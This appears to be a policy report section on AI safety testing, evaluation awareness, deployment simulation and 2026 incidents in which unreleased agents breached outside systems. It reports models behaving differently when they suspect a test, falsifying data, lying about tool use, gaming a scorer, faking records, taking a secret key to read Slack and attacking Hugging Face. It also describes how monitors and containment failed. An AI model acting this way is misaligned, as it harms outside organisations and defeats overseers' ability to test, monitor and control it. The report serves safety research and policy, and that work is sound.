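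The espionage campaign supports much of this argument. Each task looked innocent, and Anthropic caught the attackers by their activity over time. But Anthropic is the model's developer, and its monitoring was the defence that worked. A developer that accepts that hazards arise outside the model is therefore still responsible for monitoring its accounts.

Grok is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to make it. They first made the same exception for nonconsensual intimate images of adults, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't verify consent. They still think refusing all nudity can be a worthwhile tradeoff. X had a further option, because a platform can often check whether the account requesting an edit posted the photograph.

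They also limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They do not say that developers can skip testing or training models for safety.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the title he is answering is too strong. He accepts that some safeguards belong in the product or its setting, but argues that others belong in the model and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose between them.

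The case for building limits into the model is strongest for abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. If a model could give reliable instructions for making a bird flu virus spread easily between people, it would matter little whether the request came through a chat app or a coding agent. Nobody downstream has a safeguard comparable to a spam filter. Health officials could act only after people fell ill, which would probably be too late for such a virus.

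Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the difficult parts were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. They added that most of the questions someone would ask while doing this would concern ordinary biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists. Such refusals would still hinder biologists, but the argument that the information is already available becomes less reassuring as models improve and can give more practical help. By September 2026 Anthropic had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and had put stronger limits on such research in its latest models, according to the radio station WDBO.

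Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can recognise a harmful request from its content, and whether anyone else can stop the harm afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, because a model usually can't recognise a request for a phishing email, but an email filter can often block the email itself. For the most dangerous pathogen work, a request may reveal enough to justify refusing it, and later defences are poor. Cyberattacks fall between these cases, because a request to find a flaw in software is just as likely to come from someone who wants to repair it.

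The limits built into a model also depend on who holds the weights. A developer that runs the model itself can combine refusals with account monitoring and tighten both when attackers adapt. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control and must rely on earlier measures, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, although it found plenty on others. It says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging evidence for limits set by the developer, but other factors may also explain the difference. Mythos was at first available only to selected organisations, Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and criminals who can already break into a company with an older model have little reason to use a better-protected one.

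## What testing before release finds and what it misses

Before a release, a developer wants to know how a model will behave with people who haven't used it yet. Most developers rely on three kinds of test:

- Automated evaluations give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results. Some measure capability, such as how well the model finds security flaws. Others measure behaviour, such as how often it agrees to a harmful request.
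- Expert testers explore the model by hand. In red-teaming, they deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- In a small user trial, often called an A/B test, some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares their ratings and habits.

These tests can find serious faults. In October 2026 SecureBio, a group that studies biological threats, examined an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when OpenAI's separate safety filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the planned safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one of several layers of protection.

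SecureBio found the problem because it already had a test for that kind of request. Other faults reach release because no tester looked for them.

### Hard tests and ordinary use

Tests also tend to use unusual prompts. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared results on these prompts with real conversations. In the hate category, 15.9% of GPT-5.1's answers to the challenging prompts were unsafe, about 400 times the rate in real use (0.038%).

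OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, repeats the company's warning that tests using challenging prompts do not represent ordinary use. Scores on these tests often don't rise and fall with the rate of unsafe answers in real conversations, which makes them less helpful. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in real conversations. On extremism, both models had a perfect test score, but the rate in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies.

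### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved schoolwork or users informally testing the model.

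A model that can recognise a test may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. To check whether it does, researchers read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found explicit signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%.

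In another Apollo test, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

Apollo was right to be cautious, because the true rate of falsification could be much higher than the measured rate. Suppose a model falsifies data only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test in half of its runs, a measured rate of 0.17% means a true rate of 0.34%, which is still low. If it suspects a test in 99% of its runs, mostly without writing this down, the true rate is 17%. Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so it may suspect tests more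 often than the measured rate of awareness indicates.

Evaluation awareness has continued to increase in newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found significantly more explicit awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. In 2025 the company declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

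Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may be careless when it thinks its surroundings are fake. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

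### The ChatGPT update that passed its tests

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic is an example of poor test coverage. The updated model told users what they wanted to hear, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. There is no evidence that it hid anything from its testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

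The update changed GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT for almost a year. In post-training, the stage that rewards preferred answers, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also added more recent data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

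The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Users in the small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none formally identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

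OpenAI therefore had good metrics and a vague warning. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new training rewarded. People often enjoy flattery, so a model trained to win their approval would do well whether or not it gave good advice. A larger trial would probably have had the same flaw and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

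OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and monitored early use and feedback for the next two days. The fault was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

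Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a version early. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it said it would announce even subtle changes from then on.

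A sycophancy test would probably have caught this fault. It wouldn't catch a different one that nobody had yet thought to measure.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI described a method that depends less on guessing what might go wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it Deployment Simulation. Suppose someone has spent several messages planning a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asks for the current price of a train ticket. OpenAI can use that conversation to test GPT-5.4:

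1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations, after automatically removing information that could identify anyone. It keeps the conversation up to the chosen message, here the one about the ticket, and deletes GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes its own reply to the same message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
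4. Another model grades every reply for known problems. If GPT-5.4 invented a price and said it had looked it up, the grader would record a case of lying about tools. If it found 200 cases in 100,000 replies, OpenAI would forecast a rate of 0.2%.
5. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results with the forecast.

The messages in replayed conversations are as varied as the ones people send, and few look like tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests and 5.4% of real ones.

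Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of GPT-5 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT's business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic from other companies' products. The results are therefore weak evidence about products such as an email assistant that another company has built on an OpenAI model.

 

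Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They revised those forecasts in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the real results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In OpenAI's best-known result, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. The comparison covers only those 13 cases, in which the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases.

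Three of the 13 cases concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on that subject, so the prompts predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. Replaying conversations is clearly better where an older test has become too easy to reveal a change. Elsewhere, ten cases are too few to show a large advantage.

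The simulation also forecasts how common each problem will be, which the challenging prompts were not designed to do. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very good and others were poor:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
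| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

Assuming that nothing will change takes much less work than running the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a warning about large changes, so this favours the simulation, but again the number of behaviours is small.

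GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, a behaviour known as calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues' audit found this when they simulated the release afterwards, so OpenAI could have discovered it before the public did. But they also forecast that calculator hacking would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, and its rate instead tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

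To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the test setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more reliable.

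The method might have caught the GPT-4o fault, because flattery can appear in a single reply. But sycophancy is not one of the 20 behaviours on the list, so OpenAI would have had to find it through the audit. The audit has been checked on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking.

### Why agents are harder to test

To replay a chat, OpenAI mostly needs the text of the conversation. A coding agent's task is harder to replay because the agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files and online services that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would be risky because the model might leak data or delete files during the test.

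Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some online services. If the agent ran a command that needed only the code, the second model could run it in the copy. If the agent tried to change something on a live server, the second model made up a plausible response.

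The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. Without the extra information, the simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the simulation fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The agent under test might still notice something that the judge missed.

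By September 2026, evaluation awareness was a visible problem in simulated deployments. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's use in Codex, the judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time. Astra showed explicit evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one contributor says a common trigger is a tool returning an error or a file having changed since the model last read it. Such errors and changes also occur in real use.

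The simulation still produced useful evidence. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The gap between the models remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either had shown explicit awareness. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use by its own employees, because customers give agents different work.

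### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat these tests, because the conversations are private. The best public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish their conversations.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three newer models. The results were surprisingly good for data that was two or three years old. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat also identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

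Public chat data is much less useful for predicting how agents will misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full chain of thought, but that made less difference, raising the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

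Outsiders can use public data to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four developers, though they used an OpenAI model as the judge and acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. But only OpenAI could check the WildChat forecasts against what ChatGPT's users encountered. An outside researcher who made a forecast for another developer's model could not tell how wrong the forecast was.

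### Why the best test needs an earlier release

Deployment Simulation works because the public has already used a similar model. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were based on people's conversations with GPT-5.2, and they would have been worse with older or less similar data. A company releasing its first chatbot has no records of such conversations, and neither does a government reviewer unless the developer shares them. An inspector can check a pathogen laboratory's air filters before any pathogen escapes, but nobody can collect a realistic sample of how the public uses AI models until one has been released.

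Even with good records, tests can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 2.5 billion prompts a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur about 12,500 times a day, so developers still need red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare disasters.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities they didn't have before. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated its system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. People will give an always-on agent different work from what they type into a chat window.

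Users' reactions are even harder to predict. Each replay stops after one reply, and the user wrote the preceding messages to a different model. If the new model is more flattering, a lonely user might confide in it more and return every night, but there is no record of that before release. Early experiments with longer simulations did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

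Behaviour can shift even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical problem varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation came from changes in what users asked, and some may have come from OpenAI's adjustments to the system prompt. A forecast that is accurate in the first week may therefore be wrong a month later.

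## AI harm that begins inside the developer's laboratory

Tests before release protect the public only if a model can't harm anyone before it is released. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were still testing the models. These break-ins are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI risk arises mainly after public deployment.

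### METR's argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had warned about this kind of risk in January 2025. Its paper *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares AI with cars, toys and medical devices. Companies test those products just before selling them, which makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, and the paper describes three ways this could happen before release.

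Stopping customers and staff from using a model ends the risks that come from their use, but someone could still steal its weights. METR therefore considers training much harder to reverse than deployment. A developer could delete the weights, but few would destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

Insiders could also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. One case METR has in mind is a few people at a company secretly deciding how to use an extremely powerful system.

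An AI agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it. An agent working inside the company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Such behavior could begin during training.

A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR doesn't want developers to drop such tests, which it considers probably necessary, but it would put more effort into other measures:

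- Developers should forecast what future models will be able to do, avoid building any they can't handle safely, and test for dangerous abilities before many employees use a model.
- They should secure the weights they have before training more powerful models, and monitor what their staff and agents do.
- They should publish how they decide whether to build larger models, disclose dangerous abilities even in unreleased ones, and protect whistleblowers.

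METR pointed out that governments already require strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone uses the results. It cited no case of an unreleased AI model harming an outsider, but one occurred eighteen months later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so the test would show their full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

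Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. On July 11 agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and about 700 eventually took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

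The agents already had a way to produce the answers themselves, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each one. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own systems and accessed a limited amount of private data, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. But the attack was more than a misunderstanding, because METR found agents that joined it after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

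OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. One came on July 4, when an internal service that the agents had misused stopped working. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day, six days before the attack.

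According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16 without saying whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21. This sequence suggests that a victim may be unable to identify the model behind an attack if no customer has ever used it. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule that applied only at release would never have covered it.

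METR's investigation has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR says the text marks every important removal. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some of its editorial decisions.

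### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. On July 30, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August.

All four happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic gave these accounts in September:

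| Model | Harm to outsiders | The model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems installed malicious software that it had published, and it entered a security company's database | It kept stating that its surroundings were simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it |
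| Internal research model | It broke into accounts unrelated to the test | It stopped when it realised that the systems were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside organisations' systems | It had tried to abandon the task but couldn't |

In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think they were attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

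The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at different points in the incident and changed the information it was given. When the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually carried on. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. A model that had honestly mistaken its surroundings should have become more careful as the evidence grew.

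In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the 30% rate may be a poor measure of how they would act on real systems.

Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The incidents took place during cybersecurity tests that the company regularly runs before release, which supports METR's conclusion for a reason METR hadn't given. To measure how dangerous a model is, testers remove its safeguards and ask it to attack something, so the test can be dangerous too, and more testing before release means running more such tests.

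Other companies and testers had similar problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions a disclosure by Meta. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

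OpenAI's own review also grew, and by September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had gone too far on their websites during training and testing. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four were Australian government bodies. A notification doesn't mean that an organisation suffered damage. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that some models had only used internet access in unintended ways, and that Hugging Face was still the worst case it had found. But it was analysing about 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months.

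### How closely these events resemble a laboratory escape

Anthropic's incidents closely resemble ordinary laboratory accidents. Like the CDC staff who sent out dangerous samples in 2014, the people running the tests wrongly believed that a precaution was in place, and the outsiders had no reason to protect themselves. The missing filter at Sverdlovsk is another good comparison for these incidents, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four.

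The Hugging Face attack has less of a parallel in virology, because viruses mutate and spread but don't look for weaknesses in a building, share what they find or divide up the work. Containment for models that can do these things has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, including ones its designers haven't thought of.

The aftermath was much less dangerous than an outbreak. An escaped flu virus can reproduce in anyone it infects, whereas OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers and the company could shut them down. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published comes closer to an escaped pathogen because it ran on other people's machines, but it reached 15 systems and did not keep spreading from one to the next. The closest equivalent to an escaped virus would be a copy of a model's weights running on computers that the developer doesn't control.

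### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

OpenAI paused some of its research twice after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on August 18, in one type of training for its latest models. The company also postponed its largest planned training run and expanded its automatic monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

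On September 20 an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. Nobody appears to have been harmed. In a pathogen laboratory this would be an exposure without an infection. The training already penalised such behaviour, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI abandoned that training run and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running, as though its unreleased models were the more urgent danger.

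The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules required staff to pause activity if, within 30 minutes, they couldn't rule out a false alarm about a critical security breach. Either this alert had a lower priority or staff were slow to follow the rule.

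OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets different safeguards for research, internal deployment and public deployment. This paragraph relies on a Japanese news article about it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the run.

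A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control system fails. An agent that takes one action a second could take 9,000 actions in two and a half hours but only 35 in 35 seconds. The new limit doesn't cover the time before anyone notices a problem, so if detection took 15 minutes again, the agent could take 900 actions before the stop order.

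Isolation mostly ends when OpenAI's employees start using a model in their work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI recognises that this greatly changes the risk, so before employees can use a model, it must pass tests of its behaviour and of how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Once it is in use, the company depends on the model's training, automatic filters and monitoring of everything the model does. A virology laboratory has no equivalent stage, because staff never take a virus out of containment to help with their other work.

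These are serious measures, but OpenAI wrote the rules and decides whether it has met them. The measures may also have gaps. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October, three weeks after training resumed.

### Would a Select Agent Program for AI have helped?

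The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made an early proposal for outside control. In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the Select Agent Program and concluded that it was a good precedent for licensing AI developers, because it covers research as well as use and leaves low-risk work alone.

By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about 10. By late 2021 it had also prevented about 10 potentially hazardous experiments. These figures show that officials used their powers, but they don't measure how many accidents this prevented. The study also relied on interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme and may have been inclined to think well of it.

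Several of the programme's tools would fit an AI laboratory, though the 2026 incidents suggest that some would have helped much more than others.

Containment would have helped most. A ban on testing models' hacking abilities on internet-connected machines would have covered all four Anthropic incidents. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen told them that the causes were both inadequate controls and models that had improved faster than expected.

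Inspection would have made that rule more effective. An inspector with a list of checks could have tried to reach an outside website from the partner's test machines and found the mistake in minutes. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think checklists work well for known hazards like this one. Checklists are less useful against a model that finds a weakness nobody has listed.

Inspecting an AI developer would also require a great deal of computing power and access to the developer's records. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse one incident. Unlike pathogens, AI agents can also falsify the records that inspectors rely on. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained entries that agents had successfully faked, although only on a small scale.

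OpenAI has voluntarily begun to let in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Unlike Select Agent inspectors, these assessors work under agreements with the company they assess.

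Regulators could require developers to register each frontier model when training begins, along with any test that removes its safeguards, just as laboratories must register each select agent. Officials would then have known about OpenAI's unreleased research model before Hugging Face encountered it. Registering only the companies would have achieved little, since everyone already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had frontier models.

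Such a system would need a rule for which models to include. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, required safeguards during development only for models that reached its highest risk level, "Critical". On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. By then, less capable models had already broken into Hugging Face, so a government that copied OpenAI's threshold would have acted too late to prevent the break-in.

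Anderson-Samways and Acharya foresaw this difficulty. They criticise the Select Agent Program for relying on a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous, and prefer Canada's system, which combines a list with a risk assessment for other potentially dangerous research. Where nobody can assess the risk reliably, they propose slowing or pausing development. OpenAI's pauses suggest pausing is practical for a few days or weeks, at least when a company chooses to.

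Staff vetting would have made no difference to these incidents, because no employee stole anything or told a model to attack an outsider. Vetting is still a sensible protection against the theft and insider misuse that METR described. The models had more access than most employees need, and background checks can't assess a model. Developers use alignment tests instead, but Anthropic's tests did not detect the problem.

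Reporting incidents promptly would probably have helped, but only after someone had noticed them. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. Two of the affected companies didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to 千龙网. Anthropic's final search covered about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely.

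Under its new voluntary policy, OpenAI will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving outsiders generally take longer. The delay is understandable, because publishing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers, but the public may wait longest to hear about harm to other organisations. A confidential report to a regulator could come sooner. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record all such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

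The Select Agent Program's most valuable feature for AI may be that someone outside the laboratory can block an experiment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour. This resembles the approval a virologist needs before an experiment, except that OpenAI currently approves its own training.

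### Where the law begins

Pathogen rules apply before a laboratory receives a select agent or begins a risky experiment, but the European Union's AI Act generally doesn't apply until a company places an AI model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the exemption probably still covers a test that reaches the real world by accident.

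The Act's rules for general-purpose models narrow this gap. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that frontier models easily exceed. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It must also reduce systemic risks that come from developing the model, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, agree to assess risks throughout a model's life.

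These duties fall on "providers", which the Act defines as those who place a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that intends to sell a frontier model in Europe therefore has good reason to manage risks during development. But the Act probably doesn't apply to a research model that a company keeps entirely to itself, as OpenAI did with the one that led the Hugging Face attack.

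OpenAI's policy is similar. Its risk process for complying with European and Californian law covers models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model might evade oversight. That exception is relevant to what happened in July, but it would not cover theft of the weights or misuse by an employee.

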